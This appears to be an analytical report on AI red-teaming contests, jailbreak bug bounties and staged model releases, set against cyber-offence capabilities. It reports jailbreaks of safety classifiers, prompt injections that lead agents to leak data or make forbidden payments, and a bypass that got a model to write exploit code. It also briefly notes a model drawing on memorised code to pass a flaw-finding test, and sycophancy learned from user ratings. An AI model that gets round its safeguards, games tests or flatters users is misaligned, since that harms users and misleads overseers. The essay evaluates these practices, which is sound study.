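In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted an exercise that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The organisers reported 2,244 participants and over 17,000 conversations with eight language models from different developers. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose among 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden number or state a falsehood.

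Eight models and 21 challenges make 168 combinations, so each combination received only about 100 conversations on average. Even if all 100 had failed, by the rule of three, the true success rate could still have been as high as 3%. Fifty minutes is also a short time to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves. The event introduced many people to red-teaming and produced a public record of their attempts, but it was poorly suited to finding anything rare or difficult.

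### An invited group and an open one

Anthropic's work on its classifiers allows a rare comparison between a selected group of testers and an open one. These smaller AI models check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited bounty, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months attacking a prototype. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype blocked far too many harmless requests to be a usable product.

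Anthropic then built a version that blocked fewer harmless requests and opened a public demonstration for a week in February 2025. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

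The open group succeeded where selected experts had failed, but it attacked a more permissive system and had fewer questions to get through. It also spent somewhat more time than the invited group, an estimated 3,700 hours according to Anthropic. Even if the two groups and the two systems had been equally good, chance could easily explain the difference. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a group working for 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time.

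The comparison is more useful as a warning against reading too much into a test that finds nothing. If the hours were independent, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of discovery was below about one per 1,000 hours. Someone could still find one in the next exercise.

### A contest between attackers and agents

In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan worked with AISI to run a larger contest testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act on someone's behalf. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic situations. They tried to make the agents break their operators' rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

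About one attempt in 30 succeeded, but that isn't an estimate of how often agents would fail in ordinary use, because contestants chose their targets, reused whatever worked and kept going after failures. A follow-up test is a better measure of the agents' weakness. Zou and colleagues selected strong attacks from the contest and tried them on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries.

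In the contest, larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. A developer whose bounty covers only its own product can't learn either of these things. The contest also produced a set of attacks that evaluators could run on later models, much as OpenAI turns its expert testers' findings into automated tests.

All the agents had known abilities, though, and the contestants were looking for ways to misuse them rather than trying to discover what else the agents could do.

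### The bounties of 2026

OpenAI now runs separate bounties for different kinds of flaws. Its oldest covers ordinary software security flaws, such as one that would let someone read another customer's data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, that programme rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month.

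OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harmful behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw. It covers, for example, text on a web page that takes control of a customer's agent and makes it leak the customer's information. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme but runs private campaigns on particular harms. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

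The requirement that an attack work half the time makes reports easier to check, but it would exclude many serious flaws. An attack that succeeds once in 20 attempts is still useful to a criminal who can send it to a million people.

The biology campaigns began as short rounds. OpenAI (2025) opened one in July 2025 and followed it with the GPT-5 round in September. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions from ten to five and kept the $25,000 prize. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

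Google launched a dedicated bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The highest basic reward is $20,000, and bonuses for quality and novelty can raise it to $30,000, according to heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*. SQ Magazine reports that Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws by the launch, and that the new programme covers harmful actions by AI systems, data theft, and hidden instructions that take control of a model.

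| Programme | Who can take part | What earns a reward | Highest reward | Announced results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | accepted applicants | a new universal jailbreak | $35,000 | none in the programme's terms |
| Anthropic, hacking with Claude Fable 5 | security researchers | no reward stated; it takes reports of jailbreaks that give help with hacking | not stated | no universal jailbreak as of 30 June 2026 |
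| OpenAI, biology | accepted applicants | a universal jailbreak | $50,000 | none with the July announcement |
| OpenAI, safety | the public | hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | none with the launch |
| OpenAI, software security | the public | conventional security flaws | $172,000, with bonuses | 409 flaws rewarded by March 2026 |
| Google, AI products | the public | harmful actions, data theft and similar flaws | $30,000, with bonuses | over $430,000 paid by October 2025 |

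Programmes that publish results are mostly those closest to ordinary software security. A company can report that it has fixed 409 flaws without much embarrassment, but it would find it harder to announce that several people had got its model to help with biological weapons, even if it had since blocked every method they used.

### What counted as a finding for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that the definition of a finding can matter a great deal. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with the more restricted Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff tested the safeguards and the company ran an external bounty. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That is about a third of the hours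 behind the clean result for the 2025 prototype. On the same assumptions, the result is consistent with a rate of up to about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone. It had restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations by 30 June, and it restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

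Anthropic investigated and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. It therefore considered the jailbreak minor. As a precaution, Anthropic had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it believed the researchers had only got requests of this kind through. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

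The comparison with other models is the right test of how serious the finding is, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling it minor. A jailbreak that gives an attacker only what freely available tools already provide reveals a weak safeguard but adds little danger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested both sets of safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

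When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get help with hacking. It also published a draft severity scale that gives the lowest rating to jailbreaks that add nothing to existing tools. This could make the programme more informative about capabilities than most bounties, because a report has to show that the model can do something other tools can't in order to earn a high rating.

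Anthropic disputed another public claim about Fable 5. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that the company examined one researcher's examples and decided that some came from a different system, while the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging a claim about its own safeguard and would have suffered if the claim had been true.

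An outside test gives some support to the view that Fable 5 was hard to break. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or computer attacks from four leading models. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A $50,000 bounty makes little sense for models like the last two, because their developers could find the same weaknesses themselves for much less.

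### Why newcomers find more, and why rewards have to rise

Software bounties have a much longer record than AI ones. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) analysed HackerOne data in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* and found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly with each one found. Rewards rise because harder flaws tend to be more serious, but not fast enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to a newly launched programme, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet.

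What a researcher can expect to earn from looking for flaw number k is

expected reward = Pₖ × Rₖ

where Pₖ is the chance of finding that flaw and Rₖ is the payment for it. As an invented example, suppose a researcher has a 1 in 2 chance of finding a first flaw, 1 in 4 of finding a second, and half the previous chance each time after that. A payment of $1,000 makes the first search worth $500. To keep each later search worth $500, the company would have to pay $2,000 for the second flaw, $4,000 for the third and $512,000 for the tenth.

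A newcomer may still have a 1 in 2 chance of finding something, because they bring different skills and haven't used up their best ideas. Ten newcomers would then make five finds on average, while one person who kept searching would make fewer than one. Some newcomers would find the same flaw, so the company would learn of fewer than five different flaws. Independent testers have the same advantage over a team that thinks alike.

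The company therefore gains from a large crowd of researchers, but each researcher's chance of earning anything falls as the crowd grows, because bounties normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Raising rewards and offering something new to search both help with this. OpenAI seems to be doing both with its software bounty. It has raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average, and will hold short campaigns with their own bonuses for newly launched features (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also plans a security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

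Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen too, from $15,000 to $35,000 at Anthropic and from $25,000 to $50,000 at OpenAI. The companies may be paying more because easy jailbreaks are running out, but the models have also become more dangerous and the companies richer, so the increases aren't clear evidence that the safeguards have improved.

The rewards may still be too low to attract many skilled people for the money alone. If one universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours, as in Anthropic's open demonstration, a $50,000 reward would pay about $13.50 an hour. The best participants presumably have better odds than average, and some take part out of curiosity or to build a reputation, though a confidential programme helps little with the second. An unclaimed prize can therefore mean that the safeguard is strong or that few capable people thought trying was worth their time.

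When a company repairs a flaw in ordinary software, the flaw usually stays repaired. But a new AI model may respond differently to old tricks and have weaknesses of its own. Each launch therefore gives bounty hunters new flaws that are easy to find, which could make a bounty valuable again even if it was worth little a month earlier.

More participants don't always produce more useful reports. AI tools now help people find flaws and write them up, and Google has received a surge of submissions to its Android and Chrome bounties, many of them poor. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), Google responded by putting more weight on quality and real-world impact while raising its largest rewards. Jailbreak reports about biology could take even more work to check, since someone has to judge whether the model's answers would really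 help a person cause harm.

### Bounties rarely look for unknown abilities

Bounty rules must state in advance what earns a reward, so bounties are poor at finding abilities that nobody has thought of. A company that pays people to get its model to answer forbidden biology questions already suspects that the model knows the answers. Participants show whether the safeguards work, but usually reveal little about what the model can do.

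Under its safety bounty, OpenAI may reward flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them. But a newly discovered ability often has no specific fix. The users who got GPT-3 to do sums step by step would have earned nothing under these rules, and neither would Heelan for showing that o3 could find a flaw in Linux.

A company could offer a different kind of bounty, for reliably getting a model to do something its published tests suggested it couldn't. None of the programmes described here does this. It would be awkward to run, because participants would have to show that the model had done the work rather than they themselves. It would also need a confidential way to report dangerous abilities, so that the reward didn't encourage participants to publicise them.

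### What secrecy hides

Participants in Anthropic's standing programme can say that it exists and that they take part. They need permission to disclose jailbreaks, even after Anthropic has fixed them, or anything about the questions, the classifiers or the models. Anthropic can publish whatever participants submit. The terms of OpenAI's biology bounties similarly restrict disclosure of prompts, answers, findings and communications.

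The good reasons for keeping a working biology jailbreak secret don't apply to how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell a safeguard that survived 5,000 hours of skilled attack from one that hardly anyone attacked. The February 2025 demonstration is the most informative of the jailbreak exercises largely because Anthropic published the figures, including the ones that showed its system had failed.

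Secrecy terms can also prevent a participant from publishing a finding that the company has rejected or ignored. Someone who attacks a model without signing the terms remains free to publish, but may lose access to the model and any legal protection the programme offers.

### Public red-teaming as a civic institution

Entrants to these programmes aren't a cross-section of the public. DEF CON attracts hackers, and OpenAI's biology bounty asks applicants for their affiliation and experience. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still in English. They also argue that AI red-teaming focuses too narrowly on individual models and starts too late, after developers have built the product. Red-teaming in the military and early cybersecurity was meant to challenge a whole plan. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red-teaming to start with questions such as whether a problem needs AI at all,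 and to continue until the developer retires the system.

A jailbreak contest can't answer those questions, because its participants only look for ways to break a product that already exists. But widening red-teaming to cover them would make it hard to distinguish from good management, and a company would still need someone to attack the finished model.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes that public bodies organise red-teaming exercises open to a country's residents. It argues that developers' categories of harm leave out problems that users would notice, and that people from many backgrounds know the norms of the places where a system will operate. A public organiser could also choose targets that a company would avoid, and give small companies testing that they couldn't afford.

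The non-profit Humane Intelligence took part in three such exercises in 2024. The first, an online exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in mild situations, such as trying to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice or a television guide to reveal spoilers. Organisers then chose a team from the 30 highest scorers to test AI products at a security conference in October. Four companies or other owners had submitted the products. The team also judged whether the US government's list of AI risks was useful as a guide to testing. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias across nine countries and languages.

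The Singapore exercise is the strongest argument for public participation, because a specialist in biological weapons may not know what counts as an insult in another language. There is little evidence for the rest of the case. Kennedy and colleagues don't give success rates or compare the public's findings with those of professional testers. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence and one for the Singapore authority, so they are partly assessing their own projects. Spoilers and bad travel plans are also very different from the abilities that most worry developers.

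One practical advantage of harmless tasks is that anyone can attempt them safely. The American exercises used them to find talented people, who were then invited to something harder. A developer could recruit for its confidential biology bounties in the same way, by holding an open contest on harmless forbidden topics and admitting the winners. This would find people whose names and affiliations would never have stood out on an application form.

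## Does releasing a model in stages buy useful time?

Expert testers and bounty hunters can warn a developer that a model is dangerous, but acting on the warning takes time. Staged release is one way to gain that time. The developer widens access in steps and decides at each step whether the last one gave it reason to stop. When a model has a hazardous ability, developers hope that the people who defend against it will get the model before the people who would misuse it.

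### When a head start helps

Let D be the day defenders learn of an ability, A the day attackers obtain it, and T the time defenders need to act on what they know. A stage helps if

A − D > T

Releasing a model in stages buys useful time if defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model. Suppose a developer shows a software supplier in January that a new model can break into the supplier's product, and criminals get an equally good model in May. The supplier has a lead of four months. If it needs one month to write a repair and its customers need two to install it, the staged release has helped. If the customers take six months to install it, many of them will still be exposed in May.

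Attackers need only one way in, so A is the earliest of several dates:

A = earliest of (a leak, a rival's release, a published model catching up, a jailbreak of the public version)

A developer can guard against leaks and strengthen its safeguards, but it can't stop another company from building a similar model. Rivals may also copy an ability by training their own model on the original model's answers, a method known as distillation. This is harder when only a few organisations have access to the original model.

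T is also a sum, made up of the time it takes to confirm that a flaw is real, report it, write a repair and get people to install it. Publishing the repair can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

Defenders usually have thousands of flaws to deal with, so a stage rarely succeeds or fails outright, and it is better judged by the share of serious flaws they fix before A. The developer also deserves credit only for the time it added. If a rival was going to release an equally capable model in a week, holding the model back for six months adds only that week. Meanwhile, everyone outside the first group goes without the model, including defenders the developer didn't think to invite.

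### GPT-2, in four sizes

OpenAI ran the first well-known test of staged release with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to write convincing fake news, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

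Between steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with university researchers. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, and the average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

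The credibility scores were a benefit of the staged release. They suggested that releasing the last and largest version would add little danger, which OpenAI could not have known in February.

Although the detector caught about 95% of machine-written text, most of the articles it flagged could still be human-written. If a model wrote 100 of a website's 10,000 articles, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones. Only about one flag in six would be right. OpenAI itself thought the detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone.

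People who wanted the full model didn't have to wait until November, because two Brown University graduates published a replica in August that they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought in 2019 that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because the work was "very easily replicable", though it might set a precedent.

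The replica cut defenders' lead from nine months to about six, and when that time ran out they still had no reliable way to spot machine-written text. No disaster followed the full release, but little happened after the replica appeared either, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the delay protected anyone. For the next seven years developers mostly relied on testing and safeguards instead of withholding their models.

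### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic returned to withholding a model on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its own staff had discovered what the model could do. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times. Such a tool can run a line many times without supplying the rare input that makes it fail. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server and wrote a working attack for it.

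Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under the name Project Glasswing. Choosing these partners was a way to shorten T in the inequality, because a company that scans its own software can confirm and repair a flaw without persuading anyone else that it exists.

Some of the lead was lost in March, when Anthropic accidentally exposed drafts of its announcement. Bloomberg News later reported that several people in a private Discord channel got access to the model on 7 April itself, which left no lead over them. They reportedly used details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. Anthropic could cut off unauthorised users because it had kept the weights on its own systems, but every organisation that joins a restricted stage gives intruders another possible way in.

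Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found using Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

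On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. Many run or supply power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, and it had reached about 200.

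In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic has not published enough to show whether it was close to finishing the safeguards and wrote cautiously, or settled for weaker safeguards than it had described.

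When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking, a less capable Claude model answers instead. The June release gave the public a Mythos-class model while trying to limit its most dangerous ability to people with access in the earlier stage. From then on, their lead depended on the filters as well as on restricted access. A bypass, minor by Anthropic's account, emerged within days of the release and led to the model's suspension on 12 June.

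### How much did defenders fix?

Most partners haven't published counts of what they repaired. The best public figures come from a separate effort, in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan open-source software. Anyone can inspect and reuse such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

In this effort, the model identifies a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, who must design and publish a fix. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results.

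| Open-source flaws | 22 May | about the start of September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 421 on the dashboard, 202 in the detailed ledger | 629 |

News reports in September said that defenders had fixed less than 1% of the flaws. That figure comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. He divided the 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger by the 26,153 candidate flaws, which gives 0.8%. Using the dashboard's count of 421 fixes would give 1.6%. He couldn't reconcile the two counts and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly.

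Most candidates are unchecked, so neither percentage fairly measures how well defenders did. Some candidates will turn out to be mistakes, and many are minor. By November, maintainers had heard about 5,087 flaws and patched 629 of them, or 12%.

The number of patches is still low. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for this: maintainers were early in the 90 days they conventionally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably made repairs without announcing them, and the whole system was overloaded. Those 90 days have since passed. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 of them would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some were surely false alarms or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings by September. But the overload looks real, and some maintainers have asked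 Anthropic to slow down.

The queue is also growing. Each day between May and November, the dashboard gained about 91 candidates, while maintainers received about 21 reports and patched about three flaws. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates. At the pace since then, the unreported ones alone would take more than four years to work through.

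*Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in April one industry veteran's view that fixing security flaws is harder than finding them. The figures support him. A better model shortened the search for flaws, which was only the first part of T.

Flaws are much easier to fix when the finder owns the code. Anthropic says business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general release, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own software. Glasswing's partners were also repairing their own software, so they may have fixed far more flaws than the open-source figures suggest. If so, most of the benefit of this release stage came from fixes that outsiders can't count.

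### How serious were the flaws?

The headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws depends on who rates their severity. Outside firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 open-source candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% kept that rating. Maintainers were stricter. According to Garrity, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

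Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) explains one of the gaps. The model rated a flaw in the program Temporal Server as critical because an attacker could take over other users' tasks. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged password. Code doesn't show who has which passwords, so a model that reads only the code will tend to get this wrong. Echo, a software supply company, also warns in the article that the reviewers probably didn't get a random selection of the candidate bugs. If Anthropic sent the best ones first, the other tens of thousands could be worse.

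Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received five findings and confirmed one as a security flaw. Three others were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why a maintainer might worry about receiving many more like them.

These corrections make the achievement smaller, but if the 62.4% rate held for all the candidates rated high or critical by May, the model would still have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code.

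### How long did the lead last?

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but it overestimated the time available.

By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos then beat GPT-5.5, so Anthropic kept a small lead over its closest rival. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so an ordinary criminal still needed a jailbreak.

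Models with published weights took longer. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that its hacking abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post from 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the comparable models "have now arrived".

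If that is right, the lead lasted less than five months, from 7 April to about the end of August. How close GLM-5.3 came depends on the test. In Anthropic's test, it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The gap was wider in Z.ai's own tests. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the ExploitBench benchmark, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, against 247. Oddly, each company reported results more favourable to the other's model, though Anthropic has an interest in warning about unguarded rivals and the tests differ.

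Five months should have been enough time to deal with a single flaw. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious one, and by industry convention the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details so that users can install the patch, which makes about two months in total. The two-week average presumably leaves out the many flaws that nobody has patched yet, but a maintainer who got a clear report in April had time to act on it. Five months was long enough for the flaws that were handled first, but not for most of the rest.

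There is little sign so far that attackers have taken advantage. Brinqa, a security vendor, tracked six monthly batches of Microsoft patches after the Glasswing announcement. The number of flaws patched rose from 167 in the first batch to 966 in the sixth, while the number that attackers were already exploiting stayed between zero and two in each. A guest from VulnCheck said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that reported flaws were far up in the first half of 2026 but exploited ones weren't growing year over year, which he took as a sign of hype.

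It could equally mean that the head start worked, because attackers had no access to a comparable model without strong safeguards until the end of that period. Known exploitation also lags behind actual exploitation, since somebody has to notice an attack and trace it to a flaw. The figures for the months after August will be much more informative than those before.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back its model's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. Two weeks may be enough to find an embarrassing weakness in a model, but writing a single software patch takes about that long, which leaves no time for anyone to install it.

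### Could small models have found the same flaws?

Holding Mythos Preview back protected people only if attackers couldn't do the same things without it. Soon after the announcement, AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, challenged the idea that they couldn't. It isolated the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small models with published weights. All eight models it tried identified one of the headline flaws, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

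AISLE used the same flaw, but it had already done much of the searching. Mythos Preview started with whole projects, and nobody had told it which few hundred lines to read. This difference matters a good deal, because o3 found Heelan's known Linux flaw far less often when he gave it more code to read.

An attacker could try to get round this by splitting a project into pieces and sending each one to a cheap model. Whether that worked would depend on how often the model raised false alarms. If a project has 10,000 pieces, one of which contains a serious flaw, and the model wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, the attacker would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the real flaw. Testing the model on pieces known to contain flaws doesn't measure its false alarm rate.

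Anthropic concedes part of AISLE's point. It wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Its argument relies more on exploitation, or turning a flaw into a working attack.

Its main evidence is a test on 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web programs. Each model made 250 attempts, five per flaw. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security notes that every attempt began from a crash that someone had already found, and that Anthropic had removed protections that surround this code in the real browser. The test therefore measured how well the models could exploit flaws that had already been found. AISLE did nearly the reverse, so both results can be true.

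The jump from 2 to 181 also depends heavily on two flaws, which Mozilla has since patched. According to Anthropic's system card, almost every successful attack used them, and without them Mythos Preview took full control in less than 5% of attempts. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody outside the company has repeated it. AISI's network simulations are better evidence that the model could do something new, because an outside body ran them and the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish.

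A fairer test would require each model to both find and exploit flaws that aren't public. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports a test like this, in which GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, beat Opus 4.6 on ten scenarios, including the takeover of an account at a large American bank. The test didn't include Mythos Preview, so it shows that open models were useful to hackers but not that they had caught up.

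It matters whether the flaws used in a test are secret, because models memorize code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code reconstructed from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original code can compare it with the altered version, even without internet access. Repeating AISLE's test on a newer model is harder still, because Anthropic's famous flaws may now be in the model's training data.

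Other people were finding some of the same flaws. AISLE had found and fixed one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic contacted them. If honest researchers could find these flaws first, so could criminals, and withholding Mythos Preview bought no time for those flaws. Withholding it may still have bought time against attackers who could find a flaw but lacked the skill to exploit it.

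### Keeping back one ability instead of the whole model

With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI restricted only the strongest hacking abilities, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Release | What the developer held back | Who had it first | How long the stage lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | the larger versions | university researchers | nine months, with a replica after about six |
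| Mythos Preview | the whole model | about 50 organisations, later about 200 | two months until Fable 5, and under five until GLM-5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | the weights | vetted security partners | about two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | the strongest hacking abilities | a small group of trusted testers | no fixed period |

Restricting access to particular abilities inconveniences ordinary users much less than withholding the whole model. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't have to wait until the world's software is safer. The public can also find uses that no tester would think of, as people experimenting with GPT-3 did.

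The drawback is that anyone with an account can now try to get past the barrier between the tiers. In April, a criminal who wanted Mythos Preview had to break into Anthropic's systems or a partner's, whereas one who wants Astra's restricted abilities can buy a subscription and look for a jailbreak. The developer also has to know which abilities to restrict, so this approach works for hacking, which OpenAI had tested for and worried about, but not for a dangerous ability that nobody has discovered yet.

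Restricting Astra still seems worthwhile, because trusted defenders who have it probably have a better tool than attackers can download. In tests by Irregular, Astra completed 9 of 10 simulated attack scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13, according to The Straits Times. The scenarios weren't identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Whether defenders use the time this buys depends mostly on how many of them there are and how fast they can patch, as it did with Glasswing.

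### Testing a model without its name

Some developers let the public use a model before announcing it. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In May 2024, one of the models there was called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", and people spent days guessing who had made it before OpenAI revealed that it was a version of GPT-4o.

The arrangement has advantages as a test. Visitors bring their own questions, and they can't favour a model because they like the company. The developer gets thousands of comparisons with its rivals' models and can quietly drop a version that does badly.

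That last advantage also makes the published scores less trustworthy. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions and luck typically moves a score by 10 points either way. The highest-scoring version, which the developer will advertise, will score about 15 points too high on average. Customers may not even get that version. In April 2025, Meta promoted the Arena ranking of a Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation, but the model it released was different. Votes can also favor flattering answers, as did the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

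An anonymous preview gives defenders no lead over attackers. Attackers can visit the site on the same day, and a defender who sees something alarming doesn't know which company to tell. The developer therefore needs to check for dangerous abilities before the preview starts.

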